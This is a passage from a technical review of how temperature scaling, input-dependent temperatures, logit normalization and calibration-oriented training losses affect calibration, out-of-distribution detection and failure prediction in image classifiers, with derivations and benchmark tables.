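| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 27.1% | 23.4% |
| Wide ResNet | iSUN (scenes) | 40.6% | 28.9% | 21.3% |

The gain depends heavily on the network. On cropped Tiny ImageNet, temperature scaling alone removed about four-fifths of the DenseNet's false acceptances but less than a third of the Wide ResNet's. The two networks had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 95.2% and 96.3%.

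### How a high temperature changes the ranking

Liang and colleagues explain the gain by approximating the MSP at high temperature. The MSP depends only on how far each class trails the top class. Let $U_1$ be the average of these gaps over the other K − 1 classes, and $U_2$ the average of their squares. Expanding the exponentials to second order gives

$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

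The MSP rises with the expression in the inner brackets, so at high temperature it ranks inputs by $U_1 - U_2/(2T)$.

In their measurements, ID images tended to have a higher $U_1$ than OOD images, which helps detection. But among images with the same $U_1$, ID images had a higher $U_2$, which lowers their MSP and makes them look more like OOD inputs. $U_2$ equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps, so a higher $U_2$ at the same $U_1$ means the gaps are more uneven.

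Similarities between the ID classes probably cause this unevenness. For a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the highest logit, and the logits for vehicles were far below. For an image from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was high and the rest were close together. Raising T shrinks the $U_2$ term, so a close second class counts less against classifying the dog photograph as ID.

As T grows, the ranking approaches that of $U_1$ alone, and Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error at a 95% acceptance rate converges to a constant. In their experiments, raising T above about 100 made little difference, so the exact choice of 1,000 matters little.

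The expansion is accurate only when T is large compared with the gaps, so it describes the plateau better than the effect of raising T from 1 to 2. At T = 1, the classes with logits closest to the top dominate the score. A class whose logit is 1 below the top adds 0.37 to the denominator of the MSP, while one that is 8 below adds 0.0003. At T = 1,000 they add 0.999 and 0.992, so lowering either logit further has nearly the same effect on the score.

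### Entropy at high temperature

Entropy has a different limit. Let $\bar z$ be the mean of the K logits and $V$ their variance, the average squared distance from that mean. For large T,

$$\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T} \approx \log K + \frac{\bar z}{T} + \frac{V}{2T^2}, \qquad \sum_k p_k \frac{z_k}{T} \approx \frac{\bar z}{T} + \frac{V}{T^2}$$

The entropy is the first expression minus the second:

$$H \approx \log K - \frac{V}{2T^2}$$

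For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the variance is 1.56. At T = 10 the formula gives 1.0908 nats, and the exact value is 1.0906. Since log K and T are the same for every input, the entropy ranking depends only on logit variance, and the input with the lowest variance looks the most uncertain. The earlier inputs A and B change places because A's logits have a variance of 6.9 and B's only 1.4.

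At high temperature, entropy no longer distinguishes a clear prediction from one split between two classes. For example, a four-class network might give one input the logits (3, 0, 0, 0) and another (2.6, 2.6, 0, 0). At T = 1, their entropies are 0.53 and 0.94 nats. At high temperature, entropy depends almost entirely on the variance of the logits, which is about 1.69 for both inputs, so their entropies are nearly the same. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) still separates them, because it depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 3 for the first input and 1.73 for the second.

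A detector that ignores competition between two classes improves on in-distribution images that could be a cat or a dog, because it no longer flags them. But it can also miss a fox, if foxes are absent from the training data and the network scores the image as equally similar to both classes.

High temperatures also cause rounding problems for entropy. In a ten-class network at T = 1,000, an input with a logit variance of 10 has an entropy only 0.000005 nats below log 10. 32-bit floating-point numbers in that range are 0.00000024 apart, so all inputs with variances between 0 and 10 share about twenty distinct scores. Ranking inputs by logit variance gives the order that entropy approaches at high temperature, without the rounding problem. MSP is much less affected, because its distance from 1/K shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/T².

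### Why the two temperatures conflict

A temperature of 1,000 makes the probabilities almost uniform. If a ten-class network's top logit leads the others by 10 on average, the MSP at T = 1,000 is 0.101. Liang and colleagues' DenseNet classifies 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but at that temperature its confidence would be roughly 10% for nearly every prediction, so its ECE would be about 0.85.

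The distortion does not harm a detector that sets its threshold at the same temperature. A system can therefore use a fitted temperature for the probabilities it reports and a higher one for its OOD score. Both use the same logits, so the OOD score takes almost no extra computation unless the detector also perturbs the input pixels.

The temperatures chosen for calibration and detection can lie on opposite sides of 1. Calibration raises T above 1 for an overconfident network, as ODIN does for detection, but lowers it below 1 for an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt, which moves that network's scores away from the high-temperature ranking.

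### Detection with a calibrated temperature

The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues includes MSP at T = 1, MSP at a fitted temperature, and ODIN, all applied to the same trained networks. The table gives each method's AUROCs.

| ID dataset | MSP, near | Fitted T, near | ODIN, near | MSP, far | Fitted T, far | ODIN, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.829 | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.880 |
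| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.799 | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.793 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| ImageNet | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 | 0.852 | 0.876 | 0.895 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The fitted temperature improved AUROC in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.005 on near-OOD inputs and 0.011 on far-OOD inputs. The smallest gains were on CIFAR-10, where the near-OOD improvement of 0.0006 is negligible. The largest were on ImageNet, at 0.011 for near-OOD and 0.023 for far-OOD. However, the ImageNet results come from a single pretrained network, while the other rows average three training runs.

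Temperature scaling can reorder inputs more when there are more classes, which may explain why ImageNet gained most and CIFAR-10 least. The number of classes cannot be the only factor, because CIFAR-100 gained more than ImageNet-200. The fitted temperatures probably differed too.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ODIN did worse than ordinary MSP on near-OOD inputs for all four ID datasets, but better on far-OOD inputs for three. These results are much weaker than those in the original ODIN study. Zhang and colleagues used different networks and tuned detectors on validation images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test data. They also excluded Liang and colleagues' resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, because obvious artifacts in those images made detection trivial.

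If good calibration itself improved detection, AUROC should peak near the fitted temperature. The largest logit provides a rough test. $U_1$ is proportional to the largest logit minus the mean logit, so if the mean logit varies little, the largest logit alone should rank inputs much as MSP does at very high temperature.

| ID dataset and OOD group | MSP, T = 1 | MSP, fitted T | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
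| ImageNet, far | 0.852 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| ImageNet, near | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.829 |

Far-OOD detection keeps improving beyond the fitted temperature, so calibration does not explain the improvement. Fitting just moves the temperature slightly in a direction that helps detection. Near-OOD detection is best at the fitted temperature among these three scores, but three points are too few to show that the optimum coincides with calibration.

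The difference between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs fits the earlier fox example. Near-OOD inputs often resemble two or three known classes, and a mild temperature preserves the evidence that those classes are competing. Far-OOD inputs may resemble none of the classes, which leaves all the logits closer together, a pattern that is easier to measure at a high temperature. Liang and colleagues' hardest task, where T = 1 worked best, is consistent with this explanation, although their results on noise datasets show that a high temperature is not always better for far-OOD inputs.

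### Two classes and many

Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that temperature scaling improved AUROC over MSP by at most 1% across all their experiments. Four of their five tabular tasks have only two classes: survival in two collections of intensive-care records, signs of diabetic eye disease, and red or white wine. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of inputs in a two-class task, so it cannot improve AUROC there. Their results for the ResNet and Transformer on intensive-care and diabetes data are identical with and without scaling.

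Their image experiments, with 10 or 100 classes, are more informative. The table shows the results for their ResNets. The OOD data are other image datasets for the image experiments, and in-distribution records with one variable multiplied by 10 for eICU, a dataset of intensive-care records.

| ID dataset | Classes | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 2 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
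| MNIST | 10 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.884 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.133 | 0.044 | 0.750 | 0.755 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, temperature scaling removed at least about two-thirds of the calibration error and changed AUROC by at most 0.005. On MNIST, where there was little calibration error to remove, AUROC fell by 0.035.

Other image results also exceed the stated limit of 1%. The ResNet's AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.931 when the OOD inputs were CIFAR-10 images with one input variable multiplied by 10, and fell from 0.597 to 0.060 when they were MNIST images altered by an adversarial attack. Such a large fall is hard to attribute to a mild change of temperature. Rounding is one possible cause. Ties at an MSP of exactly 1 may have kept AUROC near 0.5 until scaling broke them and exposed the network's higher confidence on the attacked images.

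Maganti claims that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of pixels for referral to a human reader. This is true for the entropy of a single prediction when there are two classes, as in that study, but not always when there are three or more. Song and colleagues, whose classifiers have ten classes, evaluate the confidence ranking separately before and after scaling because the order can change.

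Even with two classes, the claim need not hold for the scores Maganti used, which measure disagreement between several predictions for the same pixel. These predictions come from either repeated passes with dropout or rotated and flipped copies of the image. Suppose the score is the variance of the predicted probability over two copies. One pixel has logit gaps of −1 and 1, and another has gaps of 1 and 5.

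| Logit gaps in the two copies | Variance, T = 1 | Variance, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

The first pixel is more uncertain than the second at T = 1 but less uncertain at T = 5. Scaling each prediction before calculating the variance can therefore reverse their order by uncertainty, because the softmax compresses differences between confident predictions more than differences between uncertain ones. ECE hardly changed in Maganti's experiments, so the fitted temperature was probably close to 1, where few pixels would change rank.

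### One temperature or several

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, compared plain temperature scaling with two versions that use several temperatures. Their networks assign one of 19 classes to each pixel of a street scene. The ID images come from Cityscapes, which shows European cities by day in generally good weather. The other images show Indian roads (IDD) or streets in fog, rain, snow or darkness (ACDC). The main experiments consider the same 19 classes throughout, so the detection task is to recognize a change of setting, not an unknown class.

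Calibration was much worse on IDD and ACDC than on Cityscapes. One ConvNeXt model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.008 on Cityscapes, 0.055 on IDD and 0.190 on ACDC. Fitting a single temperature on Cityscapes improved calibration there, but the relative improvement on the other two datasets was marginal.

De Jorge and colleagues averaged the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over each image's pixels to detect images from a new setting. Using negative entropy instead made no significant difference. They report better detection with both multi-temperature versions, but not with plain temperature scaling.

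One of the successful versions sorts the Cityscapes calibration images into 16 clusters and fits a separate temperature to each. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. This barely improved calibration on the unfamiliar images, but it improved detection because those images tended to fall into clusters with higher temperatures, which lowered their confidence relative to that of the Cityscapes images. A single temperature shared by all images does not reliably have this effect.

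## Corrections that vary with the input

Clustered temperatures, like those for street scenes, are a coarse input-dependent correction. If an ID image and an OOD image both have logits 4, 2 and 1, any single temperature gives them the same entropy. A temperature of 2, for example, raises both entropies from 0.524 to 0.906 nats. Dividing only the OOD image's logits by 2 would separate them, but that requires a rule that computes a temperature T(x) for each input x.

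T(x) leaves accuracy unchanged, as a single temperature does, but it can change how inputs rank by entropy even with two classes. If an input with a logit gap of 4 gets T = 2 and one with a gap of 3 gets T = 1, their entropies are 0.365 and 0.191 nats, so the input with the larger gap now has higher entropy.

The two images above have identical logits, so no rule that uses only the logits can separate them. Any such rule is limited by the ceiling $V_\text{logits}$ from the earlier section on detector limits. A rule that also uses the network's internal features can use differences that are not preserved in the logits.

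### Temperatures from intermediate layers

Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, in *ATS* (2024), compute the temperature from activations throughout the network. For each of L layers, they set negative activations to zero and average the rest of the layer into one number. They then find $F_l(x)$, the share of training images whose average in layer l is no higher than that of the input. The temperature is

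$$p_l(x) = 2\min\bigl(F_l(x),\, 1 - F_l(x)\bigr), \qquad T(x) = -2\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_l(x)$$

An average near the middle of the training range gives a $p_l$ near 1 and adds almost nothing to the temperature, while a very low or very high average adds a lot. Suppose a network has three such layers, and the values of $F_l$ are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 for one image and 0.01, 0.98 and 0.995 for another. The temperatures are then 1.5 for the first image and 23.5 for the second. If both images have logits 4, 2 and 1, their entropies are 0.77 and 1.10 nats.

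The method needs the training images but no OOD data or tuning. For ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues used a random sample of 200,000 training images. The method added between 5% and 12% to the computation at test time.

The table shows the effect on MSP for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with T(x) | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.831 | 0.995 | 68.8% | 2.2% |
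| Handwritten digits | 0.750 | 0.988 | 81.6% | 6.2% |
| House numbers | 0.737 | 0.946 | 84.2% | 28.3% |
| iSUN scenes | 0.742 | 0.932 | 83.0% | 34.1% |
| Textures | 0.736 | 0.878 | 85.3% | 56.0% |
| Places365 scenes | 0.753 | 0.711 | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| Mean of all eight datasets | 0.771 | 0.923 | 78.5% | 31.2% |

Better calibration cannot explain these gains. For ID images, $p_l$ is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so each layer adds 2 to the temperature on average. With 20 layers, a typical ID image has a temperature of about 40. On CIFAR-100, that would reduce the network's confidence to a percent or two, so the ECE of the scaled probabilities would be very high. Krumpl and colleagues evaluate the method by AUROC and FPR95 and take the class prediction from the unscaled network.

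About half of the average gain probably comes from the high temperature itself. At high temperatures, MSP ranks inputs much as the largest logit does, and the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.842 without any scaling. Dividing it by T(x) raised the AUROC to 0.922, almost the same as for MSP. Varying the temperature between inputs therefore accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.15 improvement.

T(x) also works as a detector when used alone as the score. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.867, well above that of ordinary MSP. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.892, compared with 0.917 for MSP and 0.969 for the two combined. The method is perhaps best understood as combining two detectors, one based on features and one on logits.

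The correction T(x) fails when an OOD image produces ordinary average activations. On Places365, it made all seven tested detectors worse, which Krumpl and colleagues attribute to similarities between the dataset's scenes and the CIFAR classes. Early layers were best for detecting house numbers, and later layers were best for cropped LSUN scenes. On ImageNet, T(x) raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.830 to 0.896 but lowered that of ASH from 0.927 to 0.916.

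This kind of correction can keep entropy from collapsing in ReLU networks far from the data. As an input moves outward, the average activation in some layer will usually rise above every training value. Then $p_l$ is zero, the temperature is infinite and the entropy is log K. But if the software caps the temperature, the entropy will still collapse farther out.

Density-aware calibration (Tomani et al., 2023) also uses features from several layers. It measures the distance from an input's features to their nearest neighbours in the training data and gives distant inputs a higher temperature. Unlike an average activation, this distance can reveal an unusual pattern of activations even when their average is ordinary. The method fits each layer's weight on held-out labelled data, so its direct aim is calibration.

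### Maps that compress the logits

Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, replace division by T with a curve applied to each logit separately:

$$g(z) = -\frac{c}{a}\log\bigl(1 + e^{-a(z-b)}\bigr)$$

The curve's slope is close to c for logits well below b and close to zero for logits well above it, so differences between high logits shrink most. The logits (4, 2, 1) and (8, 6, 5) give the same probabilities, and temperature scaling changes both sets of probabilities identically. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, the curve raises the entropy from 0.524 nats to 0.859 for the first input and to 1.097 for the second.

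Qian and colleagues call a map homogenizing if it never increases the difference between any two logits. They prove that if such a map also preserves the order of the logits, it never lowers the entropy or raises the MSP. The proof breaks the change in probabilities into small transfers from a more likely class to a less likely one. Each transfer raises the entropy as long as the two classes keep their order. The curve above is homogenizing whenever c is at most 1.

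Three versions were tested on five CIFAR-100 networks, with the parameters fitted by minimizing NLL on 8,000 labelled images. The first version sets c to 1/T, where T is the fitted temperature, so it flattens every prediction at least as much as temperature scaling does. The second sets c to 1, and the third fits c freely. The OOD images showed house numbers and classrooms, and the detection score was entropy.

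| Method | ECE | AUROC | Mean entropy change on house numbers, ResNet | Same, Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | highest of the four | highest, tied | +1.102 | +0.416 |
| Curve, c = 1/T | lower | highest, tied | +1.122 | +0.444 |
| Curve, c = 1 | lower | lower | +0.682 | +0.201 |
| Curve, c fitted freely | lower | lowest | +0.630 | +0.009 |

All three curves gave better calibration than temperature scaling, but not better OOD detection. When c was fitted freely, entropy fell for 60% of the house numbers on the Xception network, and AUROC on the Inception network was slightly lower than with no correction.

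Qian and colleagues then made the maps more flexible by adding a learned combination of the logits to every logit before applying the curve. ECE fell slightly further. AUROC hardly changed for c = 1/T, but fell for c = 1 and fell most when c was free. Since the network's weights were the same throughout, this is one of the clearer cases of calibration improving while detection got worse.

They conclude that homogenization protects detection. Their results fit that view, but higher entropy on OOD images is not enough, because AUROC also depends on how much the entropy of ID images rises. The curve with c = 1/T raised OOD entropy more than temperature scaling did, with no gain in AUROC. The shape of the curve may hurt detection, because ID images usually have higher top logits than OOD images, so the curve tends to compress the ID images' logits more.

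*Norm-Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ravikumar and Roy, 2022) corrects logits by class instead of by input. It subtracts the class's average logit and divides by its standard deviation. On the three datasets for which the paper plots calibration, this brought ECE close to its minimum without a fitted temperature. For CIFAR-100 networks, the average AUROC of MSP rose from 0.665 to 0.893 and FPR95 fell from 65.8% to 33.1%. Nearly half of the AUROC gain came from Gaussian noise, for which AUROC rose from 0.260 to 1.000. For networks trained on house numbers, AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.918 and FPR95 rose from 26.6% to 34.0%. The method updates its averages as test inputs arrive, so an input's score depends on the inputs that came before it.

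### A temperature learned with the classifier

A network can also learn a temperature for each input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) describes AbeT, which adds a layer that computes a temperature T(x) between 0 and 1 from the features just before the logits. The logits are cosine similarities between those features and a learned direction for each class, so they lie between −1 and 1 before division by T(x). The layer trains with the rest of the network on the usual NLL loss, so AbeT needs no OOD data. It isn't post-hoc, though, because the classifier must be trained or fine-tuned with the extra layer.

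AbeT's score is a variant of the energy score, which, with its sign reversed, is $T\log\sum_k e^{s_k/T}$ for similarities $s_k$. LeVine and colleagues drop the T in front:

$$S(x) = \log\sum_k e^{s_k/T(x)}$$

A low S suggests that the input is out-of-distribution, but putting a factor of T in front of S can reverse the ranking. Suppose two inputs both have similarities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, but the network gives the familiar one T = 0.1 and the unfamiliar one T = 0.5. Their values of S are 8.00 and 2.04, so the unfamiliar input correctly scores lower. After multiplying by T, the scores are 0.80 and 1.02, and the unfamiliar input scores higher. On CIFAR-100, dropping the factor reduced FPR95 from 76.1% to 31.2%.

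The next table averages four OOD datasets for each ID dataset. Generalized ODIN is an earlier detector with the same kind of learned temperature.

| ID dataset | MSP, AUROC / FPR95 | Generalized ODIN, AUROC / FPR95 | AbeT, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 / 60.5% | 0.94 / 26.9% | 0.98 / 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 / 82.7% | 0.91 / 47.1% | 0.94 / 31.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.79 / 76.9% | 0.84 / 52.8% | 0.92 / 40.0% |

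(The paper's summary prints 63.9% for MSP on ImageNet, but its four separate results average 76.9%.)

The temperature does not account for the whole difference from MSP. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the cosine similarities with ordinary logits, AbeT's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.5% to 30.4%. The experiments measure detection and accuracy, but not whether the learned temperature also improves ECE.

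The temperature layer is trained without OOD images, so it learns about uncertainty from the network's mistakes. The training loss falls when the temperature is high for misclassified images and low for correctly classified ones. LeVine and colleagues argue that OOD images get high temperatures because their features lie close to those of misclassified images. To check this, they found the nearest CIFAR-10 test image to each Places365 image in feature space. The network classified 76.4% of these neighbours correctly, compared with 91.9% of all test images.

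If that explanation is correct, the method should fail once the network makes few training errors. It did so when they trained on handwritten digits and used textures as the OOD data:

| Epoch | Training accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 0.373 |
| 3 | 88.3% | 0.955 |
| 6 | 96.0% | 0.796 |
| 7 | 97.3% | 0.387 |
| 8 | 98.2% | 0.079 |

By the eighth epoch, the detector ranked most textures as more familiar than the digits. This is a serious limitation because large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, and lowering the temperature everywhere then reduces the loss, just as increasing the logits does in ordinary training.

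### Dividing the logits by their own norm

The simplest correction uses the size of the logit vector itself. LogitNorm fixes that size during training. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, apply a similar idea to networks that have already been trained. They subtract the mean logit $\bar z$ from every logit, divide by a norm of the result, and use the largest value as the confidence score:

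$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar z}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent p controls how strongly the largest values dominate the norm. It is the only parameter to tune, and trying whole numbers from 0 to 10 was enough.

Cattelan and Silva study selective classification, in which a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other inputs to, say, a human expert. A good confidence score places the classifier's errors among the rejected inputs. They measure this with the normalized area under the risk-coverage curve (NAURC), which is the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all possible shares of accepted inputs and rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one.

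They compared more than 20 tunable scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 labelled images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. The table shows two of the classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL is a recent and accurate network known for poor confidence scores, and VGG16 is older and less accurate.

| Score | NAURC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | NAURC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
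| MSP, T fitted by NLL | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, T tuned for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Entropy, T fitted by NLL | 0.430 | 0.206 |
| Entropy, T tuned for ranking | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Largest normalized logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Entropy ranked EfficientNet's errors even worse than MSP did, but tuning the temperature made the two nearly equal. Normalization then helped a little more. On VGG16, no score was noticeably better than plain MSP. For 58 of the 84 classifiers, as for EfficientNet, some correction gave a considerable gain.

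The classifiers that improved most with normalization were underconfident, although Cattelan and Silva had expected it to work by reducing overconfidence. Underconfidence can make the MSP rank predictions poorly. Suppose a classifier has a thousand classes and a mean logit of zero, the top two logits are 4 and 2, and the other 998 are all within 0.1 of zero. Those 998 classes hold most of the probability, so the MSP is only about 0.052. If the second logit rises to 3.8, the prediction becomes much more doubtful, but the MSP only falls to 0.050. With p = 5, the normalized score falls from 0.99 to 0.89, because raising the 998 small logits to the fifth power makes them negligible.

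A temperature below 1 has a similar effect, and the best temperatures for ranking errors were generally between 0 and 1. The preferred temperature in ODIN for detecting new classes was 1,000. Correcting a score can therefore mean lowering the temperature for one task and raising it for the other.

The best correction for ranking was also not the best for calibration:

| Score | ECE | Average gain in NAURC over MSP |
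|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.131 | 0 |
| MSP, T fitted by NLL | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| MSP, T tuned for ranking | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| MSP of normalized logits | 0.108 | 0.068 |

(The gains count as zero for classifiers that improved by less than 0.01.)

Fitting the temperature by NLL removed about three-quarters of the calibration error but produced only about half of the possible gain in ranking. Cattelan and Silva also tested a score that sets each input's temperature from its own entropy. Its average gain was 0.063, between the gains from a single tuned temperature and from normalization. With only 1,000 images for tuning, the gain from the largest normalized logit stayed almost the same, at 0.068, while the gain from the entropy-based temperature fell to 0.059.

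Some highly accurate classifiers were worse at selective classification than less accurate ones before correction, but afterward the rank correlation between accuracy and selective performance was very close to 1. This is strong evidence that a network's miscalibration doesn't put a fixed limit on how useful its confidence score can be. EfficientNet's AUROC for failure prediction rose from 0.773 to 0.874 with the same weights and logits, so the logits contained information that the original score didn't use. The limit that remained after correction depended mostly on accuracy.

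The finding concerns errors on known classes. Cattelan and Silva found that the gains persisted on unfamiliar-looking images, including blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of ImageNet, but all of these images still belonged to ImageNet's thousand classes. At the second of five levels of corruption, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. To get back to 80.8% on the images it accepted, it had to reject 48% of the corrupted images with MSP but only 41% with normalized logits.

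Normalization could remove evidence that helps detect new classes. The logits (4, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0.5) differ only in scale, so their normalized scores are identical, but their entropies are 0.524 and 0.906 nats. If the second input is an OOD image whose features only weakly match every class, entropy ranks it as more suspect than the first, while the normalized score can't distinguish them.

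## Training losses that change calibration

A training loss, unlike a post-hoc correction, shapes the network's features, so it can increase or reduce the separation between ID and OOD inputs. Several losses use only labelled ID data and weaken or remove NLL's incentive to keep making logits larger. Most of them lower ECE, but they differ widely in how they affect the ranking of inputs by confidence.

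### Softer labels and focal loss

Label smoothing trains the network towards a slightly blurred label. If the true class is $y$, the target probability of class $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the rest. The loss is lowest when the true class's logit leads every other logit by log 91, or 4.51. A larger lead raises the loss, so the logits stop growing. A network that fits these targets exactly reports 0.500 nats on every training image, where the ordinary loss would push the entropy towards zero.

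Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde{t} = \lambda t_a + (1-\lambda)t_b$$

The share λ is random for each pair. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when cat's logit exceeds dog's by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which gives an entropy of 0.611 nats. Zhu and colleagues drew λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so one image dominates most of their blends.

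Focal loss keeps the original labels but shrinks the loss on images that the network already classifies confidently:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

With γ = 3 and a true-class probability of 0.9, focal loss is a thousandth of the NLL, and its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is about 0.4% as large. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient is 38% as large. The logits can still grow without limit, but their growth almost stops once the true-class probability is fairly high.

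Zhu and colleagues note that focal loss is not a strictly proper score, so even unlimited data would not make the network's probabilities correct. If an input in a two-class task has a 90% chance of belonging to the first class, the expected focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest when the network assigns that class a probability of about 0.65. This underconfidence can offset overconfidence from overfitting, but the two cancel only by luck or tuning.

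### Lower calibration error, worse ranking

A loss that lowers confidence on both easy and hard images can improve calibration while removing the difference in confidence between them. Suppose a test set contains 800 easy images and 200 hard ones, and a network correctly classifies all of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence after NLL training | Confidence after softened training |
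|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 100% | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 200 hard | 60% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Overall accuracy is 92%. Softened training reduces the ECE from 0.069 to zero, but the AUROC for failure prediction drops from 0.935 to 0.5 because correct and wrong predictions now have the same confidence. Raising the temperature of the network trained without softening would also lower its confidence, but correct and wrong predictions would still differ in confidence.

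Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three training runs for each loss. The alternative losses improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, focal loss reduced the ECE from 0.150 to 0.057 for a ResNet110 and from 0.080 to 0.014 for a DenseNet. They then tested failure prediction, using MSP to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC.

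| Loss | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.862 |
| Mixup | 0.862 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.846 | 0.876 | 0.861 |
| Label smoothing | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.868 | 0.855 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.861 |
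| NLL with a penalty on logit size | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.849 |

Focal loss with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 was the only one of the 24 comparisons with NLL to show an improvement, and the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. Focal loss greatly reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 but did not improve the ranking. Label smoothing did the most damage on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the ResNet110's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.814. Mixup worsened the ranking even though it raised the accuracy of all three CIFAR-10 networks.

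The harm from mixup is mostly among confident predictions. Zhu and colleagues also measured a version of FPR95, the share of wrong predictions that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correct ones. This measure depends on the least confident correct predictions. Mixup slightly improved it in five of the six cases, but AUROC fell in all six. Mixup could therefore do serious harm to a system that acts only on its most confident predictions, even though it might not harm one that rejects only its least confident ones.

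They also found that popular calibration losses made models rank errors worse than ordinary training did on ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, which classified 70.20% and 76.14% of the images correctly. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, included a ConvMixer, a newer convolutional design. Label smoothing lowered the ConvMixer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.920 to 0.860.

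Temperature scaling barely changed the ranking in comparison. When Zhu and colleagues fitted T on the test set itself, which gives the method an unfair advantage, AUROC rose by at most 0.0024 on any network. With T fitted on separate validation images, AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.018. A small error in T seems unlikely to lower AUROC that much, so the networks may also have differed, for instance because the validation images were left out of their training data.

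### The uneven effect of label smoothing

Label smoothing can degrade selective classification, even though its ideal output would preserve the ranking of inputs by top probability. That output is a fixed mixture of the true probabilities and the uniform distribution, which lowers every top probability without changing their order. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) explains the damage by examining networks that come closer to this ideal for some inputs than for others.

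Their argument compares the slopes of the two losses with respect to one logit. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an input and $p_k$ the network's probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial L_\text{NLL}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L_\text{LS}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - (1-\alpha)q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Subtracting the NLL slope from the label-smoothing slope leaves

$$\alpha\left(q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

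Training moves each logit against the slope of the loss, so a positive difference means label smoothing pushes the logit down relative to NLL. For the predicted class, $q_k$ is the probability that the prediction is correct. Label smoothing therefore pushes down hardest on the top logits of predictions that are likely to be correct.

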